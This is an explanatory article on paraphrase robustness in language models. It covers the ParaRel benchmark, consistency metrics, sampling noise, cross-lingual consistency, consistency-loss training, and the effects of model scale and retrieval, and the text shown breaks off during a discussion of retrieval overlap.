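# Why some language model answers survive rewording and others do not

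## Measuring whether an answer survives rewording

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its answer to a question can depend on how the question is worded. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Scottish painter Anne Redpath. A model may correctly complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh, but complete "Anne Redpath's life ended in", which means the same thing, with London.

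An answer is robust if it stays the same across paraphrases (wordings with the same meaning for practical purposes) and brittle if it changes. Nobody can tell which it is from a single wording. Someone who tried only "passed away in" would conclude that the model has the fact, while someone who tried only "life ended in" would conclude that it does not. Claims about a model's political opinions or moral values are uncertain for the same reason when they rest on one questionnaire in one wording. Testing for robustness requires asking each question in several wordings and calculating how well the answers agree.

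### From prompt to answer

A model receives a prompt, the user's text, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes how the model turns that sequence into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which generally contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Autoregressive models, the kind behind chatbots, predict the next token, while masked models, an older kind, fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence.

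Rewording a question changes the model's input tokens and therefore the probabilities of its answers, and a small shift can be enough to change the answer. Suppose one wording gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.44 and "London" 0.41. If another wording gives them 0.42 and 0.43, London becomes the most probable answer, although each probability has changed by only 0.02.

Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. With sampling, the same prompt can produce Edinburgh in one run and London in the next, so getting different answers to two wordings doesn't by itself show that the wording made the difference.

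Most tests of factual answers split a fact into a subject (Anne Redpath), a relation (place of death) and an object (Edinburgh). A template is a sentence pattern for the relation with a gap for the subject, so a few templates can test facts about thousands of people. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built the ParaRel benchmark this way in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They measured consistency only for relations that allow one correct object per subject, because with other relations a model can change its answer without contradicting itself. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model could name a different country under each wording and be correct both times.

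### What counts as the same question

Every measure of robustness assumes that the wordings mean the same thing, but they rarely match exactly. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that paraphrase has no universally accepted definition, and Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, accept approximate equivalence. For example, a school may say that its buses "seat", "accommodate" or "cram in" 40 students. The number is the same, but "cram in" also implies criticism of the buses.

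Bhagat and Hovy listed 25 operations that turn a sentence into an approximate paraphrase and asked two judges to rate the results. The judges accepted 95% of synonym substitutions and 85% of switches between active and passive. They accepted 65% of sentences that replaced a word with its negated opposite ("Pat ate" becoming "Pat did not starve"), and only 30% of swaps between a device and its operator, such as a plane and its pilot. The percentages are rough because each operation had only about ten sentences, but they vary enough to show that two tests that both use paraphrased questions can be very different.

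Hagström and colleagues found that some ParaRel templates produce awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh", and that some answer lists contain overlapping options. For place of birth, the list includes both Glasgow and Scotland. A model that answers Glasgow to one wording and Scotland to another is consistent in any ordinary sense, but an exact string comparison counts the answers as a disagreement.

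Recent studies filter their paraphrases more strictly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a separate classifier checked that the two implied each other. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with this procedure 92–98% of the time.

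Even so, the remaining few percent can matter. Faghih and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after adding GPT-5 as a second judge of equivalence. They measured the mismatch rate, which is how often the majority result across all wordings differed from the result under the original wording. The rate barely changed for LLaMA-3 8B, a small model, going from 13.7% to 13.1%. It fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and halved from 2.7% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. When a model seldom changes its answer, faulty paraphrases may account for a good part of the changes that are observed.

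Rewording is one kind of perturbation, a change to a prompt that should not change the answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) sorts perturbations into seven families. Four change the language: paraphrase, replacement of single words by near-synonyms, logically equivalent instructions, and spelling mistakes. A fifth changes the format, such as the spacing, capitals or separators. The last two apply to multiple-choice questions; one replaces the labels A to D with numbers or symbols, and the other reorders the options. Before comparing answers, Kamal and colleagues match every reply to the option it stands for, so that "1" and "A" count as the same answer when they refer to the same option. Without this step, scoring errors would also affect the measure of robustness.

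### Four measures

Suppose a researcher puts one fact to a model in *n* wordings, and each distinct answer *y* comes back *n(y)* times. Elazar and colleagues compare the wordings two at a time. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and pairwise consistency is the share of them in which the answers match:

pairwise consistency = sum over all answers of *n(y)* × (*n(y)* − 1), divided by *n* × (*n* − 1)

Kamal and colleagues use the majority share, which takes only the most common answer into account:

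majority share = largest *n(y)* ÷ *n*

Neither formula refers to the truth. Consistent accuracy does, and it gives no partial credit:

consistent accuracy = facts answered correctly under every wording ÷ all facts tested

The fourth measure describes a whole test set. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, consider a set of equivalent prompt formats and subtract a model's accuracy under the worst format from its accuracy under the best:

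spread = highest accuracy under any prompt − lowest accuracy under any prompt

Running every question under every format soon takes too much computation, so Sclar and colleagues set a fixed limit and estimate the highest and lowest scores across formats from small batches of questions.

A model might answer five wordings of the question about Redpath's death with Edinburgh, Edinburgh, London, Edinburgh and Glasgow. Five wordings make ten pairs, and the answers match only in the three pairs where both are Edinburgh, so pairwise consistency is 3/10. The majority share is 3/5. The fact does not count towards consistent accuracy, because two of the wordings drew a wrong answer. The table compares this case with three others.

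| Answers to five wordings | Pairwise consistency | Majority share | Credit for consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh ×3, London, Glasgow | 3/10 | 3/5 | No |
| Edinburgh ×3, London ×2 | 4/10 | 3/5 | No |
| London ×5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Edinburgh ×5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Only pairwise consistency differs between the top two rows, because it depends on how the minority answers are distributed. It can also be lower than the majority share on the same data, so a 30% from one study and a 60% from another could describe identical behaviour. Faghih and colleagues report a related measure, the chance that two randomly drawn wordings disagree. Their formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice, so it gives 14/25 for the top row, while counting only pairs of distinct wordings gives 7/10.

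The number of wordings also affects the score. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, its consistent accuracy would be about 59% with five wordings and 35% with ten. ParaRel has 2 to 20 templates per relation, so the test is stricter for relations with more templates. Spread also depends on the number of prompts, because adding one can widen the range but never narrow it. Having few possible answers can instead make a model look more consistent, since the majority share on a yes-or-no question cannot fall below one half, however erratic the model is.

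The third row of the table shows that consistency and correctness are separate properties. A model that says "London" whenever anyone asks where a person died has perfect pairwise consistency and a perfect majority share, but it is wrong about everyone who died elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues included a similar baseline, which always gives the most common object for a relation, and it scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy. Real models can also repeat a wrong answer on a single fact. BERT-large, a masked model from 2018, attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under each of three wordings, so its consistency was perfect and its accuracy was zero. For iCloud, which belongs to Apple, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony, so it scored zero on both measures.

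### Stable averages and changing answers

Most published scores are averages over many questions, and an average can stay the same while the individual answers change. For example, on a ten-question test, a model might get questions 1 to 7 right under prompt A and questions 4 to 10 right under prompt B. It scores 70% under both prompts, so the spread is zero. But it gets only questions 4 to 7 right under both, so its consistent accuracy is 40%. It gets each of the other six right under only one prompt. The two averages would be the same if the model got the same seven questions right under both prompts.

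Rewording can change many of a model's individual results while barely moving its average accuracy. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics, and rewording usually moved average accuracy by less than five percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wordings and by majority vote across wordings, but the mismatch rate was 23.1%. Some of those mismatches may only be switches between a wrong answer and a declined one, which the graders counted separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the larger GPT-4o scored 79.2% both ways, but the result changed on 9.7% of the problems. None of the 13 models is a frontier model of 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about the current leaders. Average accuracy can still hide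 changed results in any model, because gains and losses cancel out.

Rewording also affects models that take images as well as text. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four of these models with reworded questions about pathology slides and found no detectable change in accuracy, but the answers to 8–23% of the items changed. The stable average would do little to reassure a doctor relying on such a system for one patient, because that patient's answer could still depend on how the question was worded.

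### Wording effects and sampling noise

If a model samples its replies, some will differ between two runs of the same prompt, so a study that collects only one reply per wording will mistake some of this random variation for sensitivity to wording. The usual precaution is greedy decoding, which both Kamal and Faghih and their colleagues use.

Greedy decoding removes most of the noise but not all of it. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The cause lies in the servers. They process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size affects the order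 in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a very slightly different sum, enough to tip a close contest between two tokens. After He replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical. (Queens is in New York City, so the 80 texts did not even disagree about the birthplace.)

A more direct method is to measure the noise and compare it with the effect of rewording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports how often two sampled answers differ in correctness when the wording is the same and when it is different. They differed more often across wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 6.6% for repeats and 17.2% across wordings. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left correctness little room to vary. Repeated greedy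 runs also differed in 0.2–4.9% of cases, so a study that uses greedy decoding and finds a wording effect of two or three percent still needs repeats to check that the effect isn't noise.

For a pair of wordings, the gap between the two rates is the squared difference between the model's chances of answering correctly under each. Let *p* and *q* be those chances. Two samples differ in correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) under one wording and 2*q*(1 − *q*) under the other, which averages to *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). One sample from each wording differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives (*p* − *q*)². This is zero when the wording doesn't affect the model's chances, however noisy the individual answers. The 10.6-point gap for Qwen-3 8B is about what would result if one pair of wordings in ten turned a certain success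 into a certain failure and the rest had no effect.

The amount of noise to remove depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4% and sampling for 34%, so a researcher who counted ideas from one reply per prompt would mostly be measuring random variation between replies.

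Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the general accounting:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

Averaging several replies to each question reduces the variance from differences between replies to the same question. Comparing results question by question, instead of comparing overall scores, removes much of the variance between questions, because a hard question is hard on both sides of the comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant under a conventional test. With both methods, the threshold drops to 2–4 points, and the same arithmetic applies when comparing one model under two wordings.

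Repeating a single prompt, however many times, cannot show whether an answer survives rewording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected important genes from a fixed table of data. Their lists were highly stable when researchers repeated a prompt but differed when the prompt changed. Two of the prompts differed only in whether they stressed statistical significance or the size of the effect. A biologist might well consider these different requests, in which case the models were right to answer them differently.

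## The ParaRel test and the kinds of fact that stay consistent

Some kinds of fact survive rewording much better than others. The standard figures come from the ParaRel study by Elazar and colleagues, which tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early masked models released in 2018 and 2019. BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 92% of pairs when the question was what a city is the capital of, but in only 44% when it was who owns something.

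### How the test works

ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations. Elazar and colleagues began with one template per relation from LAMA, an earlier collection of fill-in-the-blank facts. They added usable paraphrases from an automatically generated set, searched Wikipedia for sentences that linked known subjects and objects, and wrote more templates themselves. Graduate students then compared a sample of the new templates with the originals and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases. (Hagström and colleagues later released a corrected version, ParaRel*.)

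The facts come from a database aligned with Wikipedia. Elazar and colleagues kept the 26,813 facts whose object is a single token for every model and scored consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct object per subject.

For each relation, Elazar and colleagues listed all the objects that are correct for some subject, and took the most probable item on that list as the model's answer. Without this restriction, a model might complete "originally aired on" with "tv", which is sensible English but doesn't name a channel. The list makes the task easier, so unrestricted answers would probably have been less consistent.

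### What BERT-large got right, and how often

Averaged over the 31 relations, BERT-large answered 48.1% of facts correctly under the original LAMA template. Its pairwise consistency was 61.1% and its consistent accuracy was 29.5%. RoBERTa-large scored lower on all three measures, at 43.2%, 56.3% and 22.5%.

BERT-large gave the right answer under at least one template for 65.7% of facts, and under every template for 29.5%. It therefore got about 36% of facts right under some wordings and wrong under others.

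Pairwise consistency was 65.2% for facts that BERT-large got right with at least one template and 48.1% for facts it got wrong with every template. Agreement between wordings is therefore only weak evidence that the model knows a fact, because it gave the same wrong answer in almost half of the pairs for facts it never got right.

More training text went with higher consistency only past a certain point. Elazar and colleagues tested four RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Accuracy rose at each step, from 11.2% to 17.3%, 22.1% and 38.0%. Consistency fell from 37.1% to 29.8%, then rose to 31.5% and 50.6%. The model trained on the least text was also much smaller than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the amount of text. The first three models were also less accurate than a program that always gives the most common answer (23.1%), so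 changes in their consistency are weak evidence about knowledge.

BERT did better than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa had more training text. Elazar and colleagues suggest this is because Wikipedia made up most of BERT's text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, so other sources in RoBERTa's text could contradict Wikipedia. They did not test this explanation.

### Why capital-of might be steadier than owned-by

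Elazar and colleagues left the causes of consistency to future work, but accuracy explains part of it. If a model is right about 95% of facts under each of two wordings, its answers can differ for at most 10% of facts, because two right answers always match. Any relation on which a model is highly accurate will therefore look consistent. In the ParaRel results, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.82 for BERT-large.

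Models of that period do seem to have been accurate on the capital-of relation. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) set aside the LAMA facts that simple guessing models could get right. On the remaining, harder facts, hand-written prompts produced the right answer for 73.7% of capital-of facts and 30.4% of owned-by facts.

Consistency can also come from guessing. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and picks its answer to each wording independently, choosing answer *y* with probability *p(y)*. Two wordings then agree with this probability:

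expected pairwise consistency = sum over all answers of *p(y)*²

If a model guesses independently between two equally likely answers, its guesses for two wordings of a question will match 50% of the time. With six equally likely answers, as for continents, they will match 17% of the time. If one answer has a probability of 80%, they will match at least 64% of the time, however many other answers there are. A model can therefore look consistent on a relation without knowing the facts if there are few plausible answers or one dominant answer.

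Dominant answers were common in early models. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) counted the answers given to templates in several languages. For "is developed by", the most frequent answer was Microsoft in English, German, Dutch and Italian, which fits with BERT-large consistently naming Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger. For "was created in", the most frequent answer was Japan in English, but Germany in German, the Netherlands in Dutch and Italy in Italian.

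However, a dominant answer cannot explain why capital-of was more consistent than owned-by. The guessing models in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* got only 1 of 233 capital-of facts right, since almost every capital belongs to a different country. They got 131 of 687 owned-by facts and 668 of 977 native-language facts right. If dominant answers were the main cause of consistency, owned-by should have been the more consistent relation.

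#### Answers guessable from the name

A model can sometimes guess a fact from the subject's name. *E-BERT* (2019) measured how often this happens in LAMA by asking BERT in which language each part of a person's name is common. If BERT linked either "Jean" or "Marais" with French, the question about Jean Marais's native language was removed, because BERT could have guessed the answer from his name. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native language, 63% of those about language used and 56% of those about nationality. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) also lists naming cues, along with words shared by subject and object, among the reasons models can predict facts that are absent from their training text.

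In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether such cues produce consistent answers. They put invented people, towns, companies and works into ParaRel templates, so the models had no fact to recall. They counted an answer as consistent if it was among the model's three most probable under at least five wordings, a looser standard than ParaRel's.

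Saynova and colleagues collected 1,868 invented facts for which GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, gave the same answer across rewordings, and 2,062 for Llama 2 13B, a larger model from 2023. GPT-2 XL answered that Serok Nuvrome, an invented person, was a citizen of Ukraine under six wordings, apparently because of the name. It answered that Balo Windhair, also invented, was a citizen of Canada under five wordings. That answer came from the template, since Canada was also a likely completion when "He" or "She" replaced the name.

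Another 1,771 steady prompt-and-answer pairs from GPT-2 XL passed all the filters for name and template cues, and 938 of them were about the country or region of an invented capital. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the invented names sounded like place names from particular countries. Some of BERT-large's 92% on capital-of may therefore also come from place names, although nobody ran the same test on BERT.

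#### Standard phrasing

English has a stock phrase for capitals, "is the capital of", and a model may see it so often in training that it learns the relation well. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) had a small English model choose among five candidate answers. Its accuracy was 92–100% for capital-of, continent and official language, but no better than guessing for place of death. They attribute the high accuracy to frequent, formulaic phrases, and for continents also to the short list of possible answers, but they did not vary the phrasing in training to check.

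Stock phrasing may also make the test easier. The six capital-of templates that Saynova and colleagues took from ParaRel all contain "the capital of" or "the capital city of". Their wording varies much less than that of the eight templates for place of death, which include "died in", "expired at", "succumbed at" and "lost their life at". ParaRel doesn't match relations for how much their wordings differ, which a study would need to do to separate the effect of the relation from that of its templates.

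*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of phrasing. It trained small models on facts about capitals, currencies, populations, company founders and birth years in a single run. The models learned all five relations almost equally well, giving the right answer 98–99% of the time in the statement form used for training. They differed in their earlier training on other facts, which had come either as statements only or in five different forms.

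After training only on statements, accuracy on a request in the form of a list was 0.2% for capitals, 0.4% for currencies, 3.8% for populations and 34.4% for birth years. Just ending the trained statement with a colon cut accuracy on capitals from 98.3% to 20.0%. After training on five forms, accuracy on the list request was 97–99% for every relation.

Capitals had no advantage once the training was equal. This evidence suggests that the variety of forms in which a relation appears in training matters more than its subject matter. That would account for the ParaRel result if ordinary text states capitals in more ways than ownership, but neither study measured this. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency comes from a single stock phrase.

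Even so, models process relations partly as units. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 2 for neurons, the network's basic computing elements, whose activity distinguished one relation from others. For each of 12 relations, they switched off the top 3,000 neurons, out of 835,584 candidates in the smaller model. Accuracy on new facts of the same relation fell in most cases, while switching off 3,000 random neurons changed little. A wording that fails to activate a relation's neurons might therefore disrupt recall of many of its facts at once. This is conjecture, since Liu and colleagues measured accuracy but not consistency across paraphrases.

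### Syntax

Paraphrases can differ in vocabulary, grammar or both. Elazar and colleagues separated the two by comparing templates that differed only in syntax, which they defined by the grammatical path between subject and object. BERT-large gave the same answer to 67.5% of such pairs. When both the path and the main words were the same, leaving only changes such as tense or word order, the figure was 78.7%, so even these small changes altered about one answer in five. Both comparisons cover only some of the templates, so they aren't directly comparable with the overall 61.1%.

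*Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses 34 million prompts built to a common design to control syntax more tightly. The same information is added to a prompt either in a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of") or in a noun phrase ("The city Paris is the capital of"). The added information can also describe the answer instead of the subject, as in "which is a country".

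On the Wikipedia-based facts, BERT answered 27.9% correctly with no added information. A clause describing the answer raised this to 36.5%, but a noun phrase with the same content lowered it to 26.3%. RoBERTa and a related model called Luke also did much better with the clause. These are best-case figures, because Linzbach and colleagues chose the description that most favoured the right answer.

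The effect of using a clause or a noun phrase depended on the kind of relation and on whether the phrase described the answer or the subject. When it described the answer, BERT's accuracy on the two capital relations was almost the same for both forms, at 62% and 61%. On relations that allow several correct answers, it was 35% with a clause and 19% with a noun phrase. When the phrase described the subject, the gap was six points for capitals and close to zero for relations with several answers. Calling capitals a robust relation is therefore too general, since BERT handled some changes to those prompts better than others.

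Elazar and colleagues also recorded BERT-large's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the blank in each sentence. The activations grouped mainly by template, so sentences about different countries in the same wording usually had more similar activations than sentences about one country in different wordings. For most of the models, the strength of this grouping in a relation had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were. The part of the activations that determines the answer is apparently too small to show up in an overall comparison.

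### Other languages

Consistency in English does not carry over to other languages. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 more languages with five translation systems to create mParaRel. Native speakers reviewed samples in 11 languages, judged 16% of the templates wrong and amended another 20%. Their corrections changed the results by only one or two points.

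The two models tested, mBERT and XLM-R, both averaged 43% pairwise consistency across languages. In English, mBERT scored 53%, the same as the English-only BERT. Poor translations in the unreviewed languages may explain some of the gap, but the small effect of the corrections suggests that translation quality isn't the main cause.

Japanese seemed to be an exception. mBERT was about as consistent in Japanese (52%) as in English, but only 15% of its Japanese answers were correct, against 35% in English. It often repeated the same frequent wrong answer. Fierro and Søgaard therefore also counted the pairs of wordings in which both answers were right, a more lenient measure than consistent accuracy. On this measure, mBERT scored 10% in Japanese and 28% in English. Removing the final full stop also changed mBERT's consistency, raising it from 46% to 51% in Chinese and lowering it from 55% to 52%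 in Japanese.

A model may also fail to recall in one language a fact it learned in another. Oji and colleagues continued training their English model on Persian text, once with the full text and once without any sentence that mentioned the subjects of the test facts. With the full text, the model answered 96% of capital-of questions correctly in Persian. Without those sentences, it answered 48% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five options. For continents, the figure fell from 92% to 52%. The model's English training was the same both times, and these were the relations it answered most accurately in English, so most of its success in Persian must have come from training on the facts in Persian.

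### Training a model to be consistent

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting missing words but doesn't compare its answers to two paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the full sets of probabilities the model gives for each. Comparing only the top answers wouldn't work, because training makes many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the top answer, and so the penalty, unchanged.

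Let *P(y)* and *Q(y)* be the probabilities that a model gives answer *y* under two wordings. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *Q* is from *P*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all answers of *P(y)* × log(*P(y)* ÷ *Q(y)*)

It is zero when the probabilities are identical. Because *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) and *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) usually differ, Elazar and colleagues added the two:

consistency loss = sum over all pairs of wordings of *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*)

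Suppose there are only two possible answers. If one wording gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other gives them 40% and 60%, the loss is 0.16 with natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 90% and 10% for one wording and 10% and 90% for the other, the loss is 3.5. The top answer changes in both cases, but the loss is much larger when the conflicting predictions are confident.

Training minimised a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary one:

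total loss = λ × consistency loss + ordinary word-prediction loss

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on only three relations (a work's original language, what something is named after, and a programme's original network), used three more to choose settings, and tested the result on the other 25. They also trained versions that left out one of the two losses.

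| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training with both losses raised consistency by 5.8 points on relations outside the training set, so the model had learned something general about paraphrases. The ordinary loss alone gave 2.7 of those points, which means practice on ParaRel's sentences accounts for nearly half the gain.

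The bottom row is for a model trained only for consistency. The consistency loss is zero for any model that gives the same probabilities under every wording, whether or not those probabilities favour the right answer. The easiest way to achieve that is to make the predictions depend less on the subject. Accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that always giving the most common answer would score on these relations.

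Elazar and colleagues also trained the more consistent model for reading comprehension, a practical task, but it did no better than ordinary BERT on reworded questions.

Faghih and colleagues later tested a method that requires no retraining, in which models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, correct answers from GPT-4.1 rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, while wrong answers barely changed. For GPT-3.5-turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined far fewer questions. Counting only correct answers would miss that GPT-3.5-turbo gave about 29 more wrong answers per hundred questions and only about three more correct ones.

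### Newer models

Studies of newer models mostly average over relations, so there are no figures for a 2025 or 2026 model that are directly comparable to BERT-large's 92% and 44%. Newer models are still inconsistent, though. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as right, wrong or declined, and for 29.7% of SimpleQA questions, the grade for GPT-4.1, released in 2025, changed with the wording. *RoParQ* (2025) extends such tests to Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its score is based on how much accuracy varies across paraphrases, and it does not separate facts about capitals from facts about owners.

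Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, come closest to repeating the ParaRel test. They tested old and new models on 7,731 facts from 60 relations, with five templates per relation, to see whether agreement between a model's answers across templates shows how likely an answer is to be correct. They measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a confidence estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and a model that always claims 50% confidence scores 0.25.

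When the confidence estimate was the share of templates that gave the chosen answer, BERT-large scored 0.310 (lower is better), which is worse than always claiming 50% confidence. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.153 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.110. Agreement is a better guide to correctness in the newer models, at least in part because they are right more often. Weighting each agreeing answer by the probability the model gave it improved the scores to 0.196 for BERT-large, 0.095 for Qwen and 0.076 for Llama. When a model picks the same answer five times, that answer is more likely to be right if the model chose it by wide margins.

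Even for familiar relations, a model's answers can depend on wording when the prompt contains misleading information. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models, including the Qwen3 family, statements that contradicted facts the models had memorised, then asked about those facts. The facts covered world capitals and five other kinds of relation. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model answered from memory by as much as 80 percentage points.

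## Larger models and retrieved documents

Two ways to get steadier answers are to use a larger model and to let a model look facts up before it answers. In 2023, Hagström and colleagues compared four sizes of LLaMA, an autoregressive model, with Atlas, a far smaller model that searches Wikipedia, and found that looking facts up steadied answers more than increasing model size did.

### ParaRel*

Hagström and colleagues first corrected the ParaRel test. Some entries broke its rule of one correct object per subject. For example, ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, so a model could give inconsistent answers that were both correct. Other entries were duplicates. "Audi R8, produced by Audi" appeared twice, once for a racing car and once for a sports car of the same name.

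Hagström and colleagues removed every subject that occurred more than once within a relation. They also dropped the official-language relation, because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. The corrected version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts, down from 31 and 23,097. It still contains awkward sentences and overlapping answer options, but they labelled these to measure their effect.

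### Four sizes of LLaMA

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. LLaMA's pairwise consistency rose from 0.67 with 7 billion parameters to 0.68 with 13 billion, 0.70 with 30 billion and 0.71 with 65 billion. Accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.70 to 0.75 across the three smaller models and was also 0.75 for the largest.

Going from 7 to 65 billion takes about 3.2 doublings, so the average gain is:

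gain per doubling = (0.71 − 0.67) ÷ log₂(65 ÷ 7) = 0.04 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.012

That is a little over one percentage point per doubling. The figure is rough because the scores are rounded to two decimals. If the trend continued, a LLaMA model would need roughly 10 trillion parameters to reach a consistency of 0.80.

Larger LLaMA models were more consistent mainly on facts they could already produce under some wording, and hardly more consistent in their wrong answers. For facts that LLaMA got right with at least one template, consistency rose from 0.69 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest. For facts it never got right, consistency rose from 0.48 to 0.50, with no further gain beyond 13 billion parameters. BERT-large, which has about one two-hundredth as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, scored 0.47 on the facts it never got right.

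### Answering from retrieved passages

Atlas answers a question in three steps:

1. A retriever converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The retriever compares this embedding with those of stored Wikipedia passages and selects the 20 closest.
3. A reader, which is itself a language model, receives the question along with the passages and produces an answer.

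If "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" retrieve the same passages, the model has the same evidence both times, so any difference between its answers must come from the wording of the question.

| Model | Parameters | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-base without retrieval | 330 million | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Atlas-base | 330 million | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
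| Atlas-large | 880 million | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Retrieval raised the consistency of Atlas-base by 14 points, putting it ahead of a model about 200 times its size. The comparison seems fair even though Atlas-base was trained to use retrieval, because its score without retrieval, 0.60, looks typical for models of this size. T5-base, from which Atlas-base was developed, scored 0.59, and BERT-large scored 0.60.

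Comparing parameter counts alone overstates Atlas's advantage over LLaMA, because Atlas also needs its store of Wikipedia text, and ParaRel's facts come from a database aligned with Wikipedia. Atlas-base and LLaMA-65B had nearly the same consistent accuracy.

Two wordings of a question shared about half of their 20 retrieved passages on average, compared with 1% for questions about different subjects in the same relation. The overlap was 53% when Atlas-base gave matching answers and 45% when it didn't. This difference is small, so something other than the choice of passages must also have caused disagreements.

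To test how much the passages mattered, Hagström and colleagues ran one experiment in which Atlas-base received the passages fetched for one wording with all the other wordings too. Consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and consistent accuracy from 0.42 to 0.48. Using the same passages therefore closed only 5 of the 26 percentage points between Atlas-base and perfect consistency.

They also supplied irrelevant passages that were identical across wordings. Consistency fell to 0.61 with passages about another subject in the same relation and to 0.58 with random passages. Both scores are close to the score without retrieval, so the benefit comes from relevant evidence and not just from receiving the same text each time.

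The reader's answers also did not always follow the retrieved passages. When its answers to two wordings matched, they were usually among the candidates that appeared most often in the passages, whereas answers that differed tended to be less frequent candidates.

#### Retrieval since 2023

Newer systems have the same two sources of inconsistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B with five retrieved documents per question, on six sets of questions. It measured how far the documents for two wordings overlap:

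overlap = documents fetched by both wordings ÷ documents fetched by either

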